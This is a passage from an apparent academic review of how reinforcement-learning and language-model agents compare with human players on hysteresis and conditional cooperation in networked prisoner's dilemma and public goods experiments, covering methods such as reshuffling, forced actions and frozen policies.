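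Researchers who study artificial agents have a considerable advantage over the economists Manski was addressing, because they know who each agent's neighbours are and when it observed them. They can relate an agent's choice to its neighbours' previous actions, which the choice cannot have affected. But Manski warned that a time lag does not automatically solve the problem, which returns in his linear model once behaviour has settled into a stable state. Data from before that point can help, although in repeated games this is often when trends are strongest. Random exploration also helps because it keeps actions varying after the agents have settled.

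### Reshuffling the data

Grujić and colleagues tested whether the slope in the Madrid data could be due to chance. They randomly reassigned the 169 players to positions on the grid, kept each player's sequence of actions, and recalculated the curves with the new neighbours. The curves, averaged over 1,000 reshufflings, did not depend on the number of cooperating neighbours.

This is good evidence that a common trend did not create the slope. Every action stayed in its original round, so a trend strong enough to do so would also have created a slope in the reshuffled data.

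The reshuffling test is less useful for detecting a false slope caused by shared history, because reshuffling separates players from the neighbours they influenced and so removes the false slope just as it would a real one. The same problem arises if similar players happen to sit together. In the last part of the Madrid experiment, the nine players who always or mostly cooperated had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own type, compared with 0.39 after reshuffling. Nine players out of 169 could hardly have produced the whole slope, but learning agents may form much larger clusters.

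To test for hysteresis, the researcher can shuffle the order of rounds within each agent's sequence. Reshuffling positions cannot test for it, because that leaves each agent's sequence intact. After the rounds are shuffled, each agent still cooperates as often as before, so a positive gap in the pooled shuffled data reflects differences between agents. Shuffling only within blocks of, for example, ten rounds also preserves slow trends, but some long runs caused by real hysteresis will then look like drift. If the researcher estimates the gap agent by agent, they can also use the shuffled sequences to estimate how large the short-run bias would be without hysteresis.

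### Forcing actions and scripting neighbours

Without further assumptions, no analysis of recorded behaviour can completely separate real dependence from statistical artefacts. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, defines state dependence by comparing what a person would do now after each of two possible previous outcomes, only one of which happened. He proves that the records alone can never rule out zero state dependence, because each person's sequence could have been fixed from the start. They also can never rule out that state dependence explains all the persistence in people's behaviour.

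Further assumptions narrow the range. By assuming a form of stability over time, Torgovitsky could conclude that state dependence explained at least 30–40% of the four-month persistence in unemployment among American men with a high-school education.

A researcher who can copy an artificial agent can observe both possibilities:

1. Save the agent just before a round, including any memory it has.
2. Make two copies, and force one to cooperate and the other to defect.
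3. Script the neighbours so that they do the same thing in both cases.
4. Record each copy's probability of cooperating in the next round.
5. Repeat this from many saved points, with different numbers of cooperating neighbours.

The two copies have the same habits and history and are at the same point in training, so any difference between them must come from the forced action or its consequences, such as the payoff.

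To test conditional cooperation, the researcher instead varies the neighbours' actions. The researcher chooses these actions at random each round, regardless of what the agent did before, so that they don't depend on shared history or follow a trend.

Randomising both the neighbours' actions and the agent's last action also fills the rare cells. With four neighbours, the researcher can draw the number of cooperators evenly from zero to four and set the agent's last action by a coin toss. Each of the ten cells then receives a tenth of the rounds, so 96 observations per cell take about 960 rounds. In the earlier example of natural play, filling the rarest cell alone took 39,500 rounds. The agent can still choose freely every round, as long as the software records its choice before overriding it.

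When an agent has stopped learning and observes only the last round, it is even easier to present each of the ten possible situations as an input and read off the agent's probability of cooperating. This method pools no data, so neither differences between agents nor trends can distort the result.

Forcing an agent's action usually changes its payoff too, so an agent that observes both may be responding to either. Editing only the record of its last action separates the two, but may create an input the agent has never met, such as a defection paired with a cooperator's payoff. Neighbours' actions raise the same difficulty. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues note that players in Zaragoza and Hokkaido could in principle work out their neighbours' choices from their own payoffs, and suggest designing experiments that prevent this. With artificial agents, adding random noise to the payoffs would at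 least make the inference harder.

### Freezing the agent

Switching off learning separates two kinds of real hysteresis. The first comes from the agent's policy, its current rule for choosing actions, and remains when learning is off. The second comes from the learning update, which uses the last action and its payoff to change the policy before the next choice. Both are true state dependence in Heckman's sense, and the second resembles the urn that gains red balls after a red draw.

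The aspiration learner from the earlier example, which intends to cooperate with probability 0.5, has only the second kind. Forcing its action gives these intended probabilities for the next round:

| Forced action | Neighbours | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | All cooperated | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Defect | All cooperated | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Cooperate | All defected | 0.40 | 0.50 |
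| Defect | All defected | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With learning on, the gap is 0.85 when all neighbours cooperated and zero when none did. The curve rises after cooperation and falls after defection. So a single update is enough to produce the moody pattern in an agent whose frozen policy does not depend on its own last action or its neighbours'.

To measure the two parts in other agents, the researcher can run the forced-action experiment twice from the same saved point, once with learning on for that round and once with it off. The gap that remains with learning off comes from the policy, and the rest comes from the update. For a Q-learner with a table of values, the part from the update is often small. The update changes only the value for the situation the agent has just left, so it can affect the next choice only if that situation occurs again.

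Economists have found that Q-learners that observe nothing from the previous round can still settle on high prices in simulated markets. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence that this results from how the agents update their estimates. Any response these agents show to the last round must disappear once learning stops.

Frozen agents can still have different habits, so pooling them can still create a false gap. Fixing the weights of a recurrent network or a language model also leaves its memory of the game in the network's internal state or the model's prompt, so its actions can still depend on earlier play. Any forced action must also appear in that memory.

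### Forced deviations in pricing algorithms

Economists already run similar experiments on pricing algorithms. Two sellers earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Simulated Q-learners often settle on high prices, and researchers want to know whether the threat of retaliation keeps them there. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated a test that Calvano and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents, turned off learning, and forced one agent in each pair to cut its price for one period.

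When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced an agent to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, nearly as often as after a forced price cut (1,013 pairs). After the forced cut, both agents returned to their earlier pricing pattern in 98% of pairs. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, as Calvano and colleagues had interpreted it, but testing only price cuts would not have shown that the rival also cuts its price after a rise. In a social dilemma, the equivalent precaution is to script a neighbour's unexpected cooperation as well as its unexpected defection.

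The return to high prices was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of last prices eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even agents with random value tables returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained agents. Untrained agents provide a similar baseline for hysteresis, since a random policy may by chance cooperate more after cooperation.

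Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked that their agents could have represented a punishment rule by writing one by hand into a table of the same size. The rule punished a scripted five-period price cut for exactly five periods. A researcher can likewise hand-code tit-for-tat and a rule that repeats its own last action, then run the test on both. If either rule does not get the expected score, the test is faulty.

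*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes an experiment closer to a test for hysteresis. The researchers briefly forced one agent to raise its price while holding its rival's price fixed. The agent then lowered its price below the original level. Because the rival's price never moved, the agent cannot have been reacting to a change in it.

Forcing a deviation for only one period can still miss a lot. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), when the best immediate price change was unprofitable, no other one-period deviation tested was profitable on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found a one-period cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best long-term plan against a frozen partner raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. A series of forced defections may also produce a different response from a single one, especially if an agent remembers more than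 the last round.

Forced actions can also push agents into situations they hardly met in training. An agent's value estimates for those situations may still be close to their random starting points, and its response then reveals little about what it learned. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices can persist because agents never update their value estimates for deviating, so a test that looks for punishment can miss the cause. Researchers should therefore report how often each forced situation occurred naturally during training, and mark the points on the curves that rest on situations the agent rarely or never met.

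## Reinforcement learners that pass both tests

Ezaki and colleagues showed that an agent can produce both human patterns without observing what its neighbours did. Their aspiration learners observe only their own payoffs and store a single number. Other reinforcement learners usually observe more, but most researchers have measured only how often these agents cooperate, so few of the agents have a clear result on either test.

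### One round of aspiration learning

The learners use the Bush-Mosteller model, named after the two researchers who published it in 1955. Each agent stores its intended probability of cooperating, p. After every round it calculates a stimulus,

s = tanh(b(r − A)),

where r is its average payoff per neighbour, A is its aspiration level and b is its sensitivity to payoffs. The tanh function keeps the stimulus between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus makes the agent more likely to repeat its action, and a negative one makes it more likely to switch:

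| Last action | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Positive or zero | p + (1 − p)s |
| Cooperate | Negative | p + ps |
| Defect | Positive or zero | p − ps |
| Defect | Negative | p − (1 − p)s |

The agent from the earlier examples has four neighbours, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A = 0.5, b = 0.4 and p = 0.5. If it and all its neighbours cooperate, it earns 3 per neighbour. The stimulus is tanh(0.4 × 2.5) = 0.76, and p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88. If it cooperates alone, it earns 0, the stimulus is −0.20 and p falls to 0.40.

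If it defects while all its neighbours cooperate, it earns 5, the stimulus is 0.95 and p falls to 0.03. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff after cooperating | New p | Payoff after defecting | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

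The aspiration level lies between the payoff for cooperating alone (0) and the payoff for mutual defection (1). A defector is therefore always satisfied, and more so when more of its neighbours cooperate. A cooperator is satisfied if at least one neighbour also cooperates. Cooperative neighbours thus reinforce the agent's last action, which makes the first curve rise and the second fall.

The second curve falls more steeply here than among people. In the full simulations it was flat or fell only slightly, probably because most agents that defect already have a low p. Starting from p = 0.1, the new probability after a defection is 0.08 with no cooperating neighbours and 0.01 with four. With the 20% error rate included, the agent cooperates with probability 0.25 and 0.20 respectively.

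With no cooperating neighbours, p falls to 0.40 after either action. The fall would be the same after either action from any starting value of p, because the aspiration level of 0.5 is halfway between the two possible payoffs. If the pooled curves still differ at that point, it must be because the agents that cooperated already had a higher p. With one or more cooperating neighbours, the update itself creates hysteresis, with a gap of 0.32 at one neighbour and 0.85 at four. Ezaki and colleagues compare intercepts, so they test for hysteresis at the only point where this agent's update doesn't produce it.

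### Where the result holds and where it fails

Ezaki and colleagues varied both parameters and found the human patterns when the aspiration level was between 0 and 1 and b was not too small. The overall response to neighbours was clearly positive only when b exceeded about 0.25. With b = 0.05, the agent in the example would move only from 0.5 to 0.56 after full cooperation and to 0.49 after cooperating alone, so its neighbours would hardly affect it.

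An aspiration level between 1 and 3 turns the learner into an approximate version of win-stay lose-shift, because mutual defection now disappoints it. With A = 2, the example gives:

- after cooperating, a new p of 0.17 with no cooperating neighbours and 0.69 with four
- after defecting, a new p of 0.69 with no cooperating neighbours and 0.08 with four.

The two slopes largely cancel when the decisions are pooled. When it is surrounded by defectors, the agent is also more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, which is the opposite of human hysteresis. The simulations showed both failures.

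The patterns also mostly disappeared with A = −1. Every payoff then satisfies the agent, so it reinforces whatever it does and soon repeats one action regardless of its neighbours.

Gradual learning also matters. As b becomes very large, a learner with an aspiration level between 0 and 1 becomes a version of GRIM, and a noisy GRIM player without learning did not reproduce the human patterns. With four neighbours, such a player would intend to cooperate after any round in which it and at least one neighbour had cooperated. This may be why it failed, since its cooperation would jump with the first cooperating neighbour instead of rising gradually with the number of cooperating neighbours.

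The learners' curves stayed much the same under several other changes, including when up to half the population always defected. Average cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, roughly as it does among people. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a low aspiration level may have evolved in people as protection against constant defectors, who can exploit a win-stay lose-shift player every other round but can't keep exploiting a GRIM player.

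For the public goods game, the researchers let p stand for the expected contribution and drew the actual contribution from a bell curve around it. The threshold for counting a contribution as cooperation determines which action the learner reinforces. Both patterns appeared with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 of the endowment, but conditional cooperation was weak at 0.5. The public goods result is less impressive than the prisoner's dilemma result because it depends on this threshold, an extra parameter that no experiment has measured.

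One simple model, the directional learner, showed neither hysteresis nor conditional cooperation across a wide range of settings. It raises its contribution again if the last increase improved its payoff, and lowers it again if the last decrease did.

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, later applied the Bush-Mosteller model to the separate question of when a fixed network raises human cooperation. The model approximately reproduced the experimental results across benefit-to-cost ratios and numbers of neighbours. This supports it as a model of how much people cooperate, but many pairs of curves could give the same level of cooperation.

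### Learning the numbers in a moody rule

Reinforcement learning had already produced moody conditional cooperators in an earlier model. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, gave every agent a rule of the form

P_C(f) = u + vf and P_D(f) = q,

and let the agents adjust u, v and q. They wanted to know which ways of adjusting these numbers would keep moody cooperators in a population. Their 1,000 agents had about ten neighbours each and played for payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5.

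They tried five rules for copying a neighbour's numbers. Usually a single set took over, but it differed from run to run, and many populations ended in full defection. A rule that moved agents towards the best response to their neighbours' last actions always ended in full defection. Only reinforcement learning led to similar, stable numbers from different starting points and on every network. With an aspiration level halfway between P and R, about 30% of agents cooperated, and the learned numbers were compatible with the human curves from Madrid and Zaragoza.

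The learned values also stayed the same when the population included agents that always defected. Overall cooperation did drop, to 25% when these agents made up a fifth of the population and to 20% when they made up two-fifths.

Ezaki and colleagues object that the pattern comes from the design of the model, and the update equations support this. After a cooperative action, the next payoff changes u and v by the same formula. Each update therefore multiplies the difference between them by 1 − λ|s|, where λ is the learning rate and s is the stimulus. If λ = 0.1 and |s| averages 0.5, the difference halves about every 14 updates. Eventually u equals v and the rule becomes P_C(f) = u(1 + f). An agent that cooperates 30% of the time among defectors must then cooperate 60% of the time among cooperators, whatever its experience. The flat after-defection curve isn't learned either, because the rule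 doesn't allow any other shape.

The objection applies to the shape of the curves but not to the whole result. Agents using the other update rules had the same built-in shape and still ended up with full defection or no stable values. Cimini and Sánchez also tried letting the response after defection have a slope. Reinforcement learning produced a small positive slope, which they thought probably came from their learning algorithm.

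The two models also need different aspiration levels. Ezaki and colleagues' learners do best with an aspiration level between S and P. In Cimini and Sánchez's model, that level led to full defection when partners changed every round, and cooperation could survive only on fixed networks. Ezaki and colleagues got the reverse result even when they used the same version of the Bush-Mosteller model. Satisfaction adjusts a conditional rule in one model and an unconditional probability in the other, so the same aspiration level has different effects. Researchers therefore can't infer people's aspiration levels from moody conditional cooperation alone.

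### Do learners explain human choices better?

Simulations can show that a learner would produce the human patterns, but not that people learn this way. To address this, Horita and colleagues fitted two learners to the choices of their Hokkaido students, alongside their two regressions (a moody rule, and a conditional rule that leaves out the student's own last action). One learner was the Bush-Mosteller model. The other was a Roth-Erev learner, which scores each action by the payoffs it has brought and favours the action with the higher score.

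They compared the models by AIC, where lower is better:

| Data | Conditional rule | Moody rule | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed partners | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shuffled partners | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods game, fixed partners | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods game, shuffled partners | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

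Both learners beat the moody rule in every case except the public goods game with fixed partners. The differences are far too large to come from the penalty for extra parameters, which is only 2 points per parameter. However, the models' prediction errors were often close. In the one case where the moody rule won, its mean squared error was 0.08, compared with 0.09 for each learner.

The fitted Bush-Mosteller model differs from the mechanism in the simulations, though. Its aspiration level was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff a student could receive, in both games and both treatments, so under this fit every payoff satisfied the students. In the simulations, the human patterns mostly disappeared when every payoff satisfied the agents.

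The fitted mechanism also does not readily reproduce the students' after-defection curve, which rose with fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that a student has A = 0, b = 0.01 per yen and p = 0.5. After defecting, the student earns 25 yen if none of the three others cooperated and 55 yen if all of them did. One update lowers p to 0.38 in the first case and to 0.25 in the second, so the predicted curve falls as more of the others cooperate.

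Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted learners produced curves consistent with their data. If those curves rose after defection, the rise must have come from differences in p that had built up before the last update, for example because some groups had become more cooperative than others. Such differences can create the appearance of conditional cooperation in pooled data.

Accumulated differences may also explain why the learners fit so well. The moody rule makes the same prediction for everyone who took the same action and saw the same behaviour in the last round, whereas a learner's p or scores depend on everything the student has done and earned so far. Usual cooperators and usual defectors can therefore have different values even after the same last round. Suppose two students start at p = 0.5 and every action gives a stimulus of 0.3. One who cooperates nine times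 and then defects once ends with p = 0.69, while one who defects ten times ends with p = 0.01.

The results with shuffled partners support this explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Bush-Mosteller learner led the moody rule by 347 points with shuffled partners but only 135 with fixed ones. Students with shuffled partners did not respond to the others' cooperation, so a better account of that response can't be the reason for the learner's larger lead there.

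In the public goods game, the moody rule uses more information about each student, because it takes in the exact amount of their last contribution. It can therefore distinguish someone who usually gives 20 yen from someone who usually gives 5, which may be why it did better in that game.

Horita and colleagues also found a positive payoff sensitivity in the Roth-Erev model and concluded that choices depended on the previous payoff. But all payoffs were positive, so an action's score largely reflects how often the student has recently chosen it. Students who acted only out of habit could also produce a positive estimate.

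A fairer comparison would give the moody rule each student's earlier cooperation rate and include a learner that reinforces every action equally, regardless of payoff. If that learner predicted choices as well as the other two, then taking payoffs into account would not improve the predictions. Until someone makes this comparison, the Hokkaido fits are good evidence that people's choices depend on more than the last round, but weak evidence that people learn from payoffs as the simulated agents do.

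### Q-learners that observe their neighbours

A Q-learner that observes its neighbours can learn to respond to them directly. Three studies of Q-learners on a lattice show how much the result depends on what else the agent observes. All three used payoffs of 1.1, 1, 0 and −0.1, a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 1% exploration.

Ku and colleagues gave each agent only the number of its neighbours that had cooperated. The larger the share of neighbours that had cooperated, the more agents had learned to prefer cooperation, so the population as a whole showed conditional cooperation. These agents can't have learned hysteresis, because they never observe their own last action, yet a test that compared only raw cooperation rates would appear to find strong hysteresis. When each agent had two neighbours, spells of cooperation lasted about 8 rounds on average and spells of defection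 about 20. An agent therefore cooperated in about 88% of rounds after cooperating and 5% of rounds after defecting. This raw gap of 0.83 must come from neighbours repeating their actions, differences between agents and continued learning.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, changed one detail by having each agent count the cooperators among itself and its four neighbours. An agent that cooperated alongside two neighbours was therefore in the same situation as one that defected while three neighbours cooperated.

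This makes the two tests inseparable. If g(n) is the probability of cooperating after a round with n cooperators, including the agent, then with k cooperating neighbours the after-cooperation curve is g(k + 1) and the after-defection curve is g(k). The hysteresis gap is g(k + 1) − g(k), which is the effect of one more cooperator. An agent that cooperates more when more of its neighbours do must therefore also show hysteresis. Such an agent can hardly be moody in the strict sense, because if the after-defection curve is flat, the after-cooperation curve can change only at its last point.

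When everyone was a Q-learner, about 47% of agents cooperated. Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of them with agents that cooperated only if at least three players in their neighbourhood had cooperated. The remaining Q-learners on average preferred to cooperate after rounds with at least three cooperators when these agents made up 30% of the population, and at least four when they made up 70%. With the threshold of three, a Q-learner would cooperate if two neighbours had cooperated along with it, but would need three cooperating neighbours if it had defected.

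Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, used the most suitable design for the tests. Each agent observed its own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours separately, which gives ten situations, one for each point on the two curves. In a population of Q-learners, about 29% of agents cooperated, and the average learned value was higher for defection than for cooperation in all ten situations. Some individuals preferred cooperation in some of them, so the average doesn't show whether any single agent would pass.

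The Q-learners became conditional cooperators when half the population instead copied the last action of a randomly chosen neighbour, a version of tit-for-tat. Cooperation rose to about 86%. The Q-learners' average value was then higher for defection if no neighbour had cooperated, and higher for cooperation if at least one had. Their own last action didn't change which value was higher, however many neighbours had cooperated. On these averages, the Q-learners would pass the test for conditional cooperation and fail the one for hysteresis.

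Sheng and colleagues also broke this result down by type of neighbour. They report that Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred defection in every situation, while those with two or more always preferred cooperation. If so, neither group's average preference depended on the last round. This fits poorly with the population average, which strongly favoured defection when no neighbour had cooperated. The average may therefore hide differences between agents, and only separate curves for each agent would show how many of them respond to their neighbours.

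The three studies also suggest that giving agents more information doesn't necessarily make them behave more like people. Agents that observed their own action separately cooperated less (29%) than those that counted themselves among the cooperators (47%). The comparison is imperfect because Sheng and colleagues summed the payoffs from the four games, while Zhao and colleagues averaged them.

### Q-learners in pairs

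With only one partner, researchers can calculate which strategies a learner could settle on. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* does this for Q-learners that observe the last joint action in a donation game, where cooperating costs the player something and gives the partner a larger benefit. The cooperative possibilities are GRIM and win-stay lose-shift. They are stable under these conditions on the discount factor δ:

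- GRIM: δ > cost / benefit
- Win-stay lose-shift: δ > cost / (benefit − cost).

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.5. If the benefit is less than twice the cost, win-stay lose-shift can't be stable for any discount factor δ below 1. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a learner facing a tit-for-tat partner does better by always cooperating if δ is high enough and by always defecting otherwise.

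GRIM has the moody pattern, but it becomes unstable when agents value the future highly and rarely explore. In the simulations, agents reliably learned win-stay lose-shift instead. Win-stay lose-shift has an average gap and an average slope of zero, so the agents that sustain cooperation best in this setting fail both tests.

The same paper describes agents that choose between strategies instead of single actions. Each strategy sets one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected, so hysteresis is impossible. The agents passed through constant defection and tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. They then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and a reversed tit-for-tat that cooperates after defection and defects after cooperation. Conditional cooperation is positive in generous tit-for-tat, zero in constant cooperation and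 negative in reversed tit-for-tat. The cooperation rate stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

### Agents with a mood

Some researchers have given agents an explicit mood, though it does not directly model moody conditional cooperation. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Feehan and Fatima, 2022) tests a learner that Collenette and colleagues introduced in 2017. The learner extends SARSA, a method similar to Q-learning that updates its estimates from the actions the agent actually takes. Its mood is a number up to 100 that rises when the latest payoff is above the agent's past average and falls when it is below, with a correction for inequality between the two players.

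Mood affects how many past payoffs the agent averages when it estimates future rewards. It also makes the agent reconsider if it is about to defect with a mood of at least 70 or cooperate with a mood of 30 or below. The agent then chooses again, with a 90% chance of picking at random. If its learned values still favour defection, an agent in a good mood would therefore cooperate 45% of the time.

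With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a past average of 2, the payoff changes the agent's mood as follows, leaving out the correction for inequality:

| Agent's action | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | +1 | −2 |
| Defected | +3 | −1 |

The agent is more likely to cooperate when its mood is better. A cooperative partner improves its mood whatever the agent did, which should encourage conditional cooperation. But its mood improves most after it defects against a cooperator, so mood alone would push it towards cooperating more after its own defection, the reverse of human hysteresis. The learned values could outweigh this effect, so a direct test is needed to find out which pattern the agent shows.

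Feehan and Fatima measured the share of encounters in which both agents cooperated. On a fixed grid, this share rose when mood had more influence and when the payoffs favoured cooperation more strongly. Adding more moody agents raised it only by bringing cooperative agents into contact with each other. In earlier work with moving agents that had no information about their opponents, mutual cooperation reached 78% with mood and 1.7% without it. These effects are large, but they don't show whether the agents respond to their partner's last action, their own or neither.

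### Deep reinforcement learners

Deep reinforcement learners use neural networks, which can handle much richer observations than a table of values can. The evidence on their behaviour in social dilemmas still consists mainly of cooperation levels, as in the studies by Son and colleagues and by Weng and Lee. Weng and Lee's agents observed five actions, their own and those of four neighbours, so someone could measure both curves by feeding the trained network each of the 32 possible combinations.

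A recent review by Zheng and colleagues describes a deep Q-network study in which clusters of cooperators grew with the discount factor until everyone cooperated. Researchers cannot measure an after-defection curve for an agent that has reached this point unless they force it to defect. The review also describes memory-two bilateral reciprocity, a strategy that Su and colleagues discovered through multi-agent reinforcement learning and that outperforms most known strategies. The strategy uses the last two rounds, so curves based only on the last round would mix situations that the agent treats differently.

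Video-game environments raise a further difficulty because players do not make a single choice between cooperating and defecting in each round. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) uses the game Clean Up, in which players can contribute to a public good. It cites earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, who created defectors by removing some agents' ability to contribute and cooperators by giving the others a small group reward. They compared the earnings of the two types in groups of different composition. The comparison confirmed that the game is a social dilemma for learning agents, but it could not test how agents respond to one another because each agent's type was fixed in advance. To draw the two curves, a researcher would first have to divide play into periods and decide how much contribution counts as cooperation in each.

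### Which agents have results on both measures

The evidence is much stronger for simple aspiration learners than for the agents that researchers now use most:

| Agents | Hysteresis | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues, aspiration learners | Measured; found when 0 < A < 1 | Measured; found when 0 < A < 1 |
| Cimini and Sánchez, learners of a moody rule | Follows from the learned numbers | Found, but the rule fixes the shape |
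| Horita and colleagues, learners fitted to people | Simulated curves consistent with the students' | Simulated curves consistent with the students' |
| Ku and colleagues, Q-learners | Impossible in the learned rule | Found in the learned values |
| Zhao and colleagues, Q-learners | Inseparable from conditional cooperation | Found in the learned values |
| Sheng and colleagues, Q-learners mixed with tit-for-tat players | Absent from the average preferences | Found in the average preferences |
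| *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Q-learners in pairs | Follows from the strategy; averages zero for win-stay lose-shift | Follows from the strategy; averages zero for win-stay lose-shift |
| Feehan and Fatima, learners with a mood | Not reported | Not reported |
| Son and colleagues; Weng and Lee, deep reinforcement learners | Not reported | Not reported |

Reinforcement learning is also often compared with imitation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* that cooperation emerged more easily among Q-learners that observed their neighbourhood than among agents that imitated others. This is a reason to use Q-learning to produce cooperation, but not necessarily to model people, who cooperate at rates of only 20% to 30% in the large network experiments.

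Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their review that behavioural experiments have not yet tested the basic principles of these models directly enough, and that other learning models may reproduce the same human patterns. Part of the missing work would be easy to do for the Q-learners. The ten-situation table of Sheng and colleagues already contains both curves for every agent, so a researcher could extract them for each agent and compare them with the curves of the Zaragoza pupils who played on the lattice, where everyone also had four neighbours.

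## Language-model agents under the same tests

Researchers have already compared language models with the Zaragoza pupils, curve by curve. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) point out in *Same Method, Different Task* that a language model responds to its prompt but does not update its policy from experience. It therefore behaves like an agent with learning switched off, and any hysteresis must come from its own last action appearing in the prompt.

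The amount of history in the prompt therefore matters. If the prompt contains only the last round, the model is roughly a memory-one player by design, and its choices can't depend directly on earlier rounds. If it contains 50 rounds, an apparent response to the last action may be a response to the whole record. As with Weng and Lee's agents, an experiment with 600 copies of one model also tests only one rule.

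### Llama 4 in the Zaragoza networks

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the pupils with language-model agents, 625 on the lattice and 604 on the heterogeneous network, and kept the same payoffs. They called the actions green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

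After the first round, each prompt listed the last choices and payoffs of the agent and its neighbours. The published template for these later prompts doesn't repeat the payoff table. Unless the software carried the first instructions forward, the agents had to work out the game from a single round of results.

The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the lattice: two sizes of Llama 3.1, a modified version of each, two DeepSeek models, SmolLM, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4. Cooperation levels differed widely between the models. The researchers used Llama 4 for the main analysis because it came closest to the pupils' average, so its match on overall cooperation is partly a result of that selection.

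At the group level, Llama 4 did well. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on the two networks, as it had among the pupils. The individual players were much less like the pupils:

| Fixed partners | Average cooperation | Standard deviation between players | Share of rounds repeating own last action | Implied raw hysteresis gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
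| Lattice, pupils | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.640 | 0.23 |
| Lattice, Llama 4 | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.579 | −0.02 |
| Heterogeneous network, pupils | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.620 | 0.21 |
| Heterogeneous network, Llama 4 | 0.314 | 0.148 | 0.604 | 0.08 |

The last column, the share of rounds in which players repeat their last action, follows from the other figures. If players cooperate at a steady rate p and the raw hysteresis gap is g, the share is p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)g.

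On the lattice, the Llama agents' cooperation rates varied only slightly more than chance would produce. If every player cooperated at random with probability 29.1%, their cooperation rates over a 50-round game would have a standard deviation of 0.064. The small spread is unsurprising, since the agents had the same parameters, the same instructions, the same number of neighbours and one round of memory. On the heterogeneous network, some agents had two neighbours and others up to 16, and this lasting difference may explain the wider spread there.

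Differences of that size would create a raw gap of about 0.08 even without hysteresis, equal to the whole gap on the heterogeneous network. So there is little evidence here that Llama 4 responds to its own last action, although positive gaps in some neighbourhoods could be cancelling negative ones in others. The contrast with the pupils is also smaller than it looks, because stable differences between pupils would account for about 0.10 of their gap on the lattice, and the computer's replacement choices may have added another 0.08.

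The narrow spread persisted when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and when they switched to Qwen3 32B. Telling the agents they were students, or giving them a gender, also made no real difference to the results.

The curves matched worst. On the lattice, the root mean squared error was 0.397 after cooperation and 0.237 after defection. The mean absolute errors were 0.39 and 0.22, whereas the Madrid conditional cooperators differed from the same pupils by only 0.20 and 0.18. After defecting, the pupils also became less likely to return to cooperation as more of their neighbours cooperated, while the Llama agents became more likely to. Twenty runs gave nearly the same curves, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch.

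With shuffled partners on the lattice, the after-defection error fell to 0.046, but the after-cooperation error was still 0.341, a difference that an average of the two would not show.

### Adding random players

Some of the Zaragoza pupils may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced a share of the Llama agents with players that tossed a coin every round. They used 20% for their main comparison and tried other shares on the lattice:

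| Random players | Curve error after cooperation | Curve error after defection | Distance from the pupils' spread of cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.397 | 0.237 | 0.101 |
| 20% | 0.255 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| 70% | 0.049 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.181 | 0.119 |

The last column shows the average difference in cooperation rate between agents and pupils of the same rank, with each group ranked by how often its members cooperated. Players who all cooperated at random, with probability equal to the pupils' average cooperation rate, would score 0.085. The all-Llama population did worse than that.

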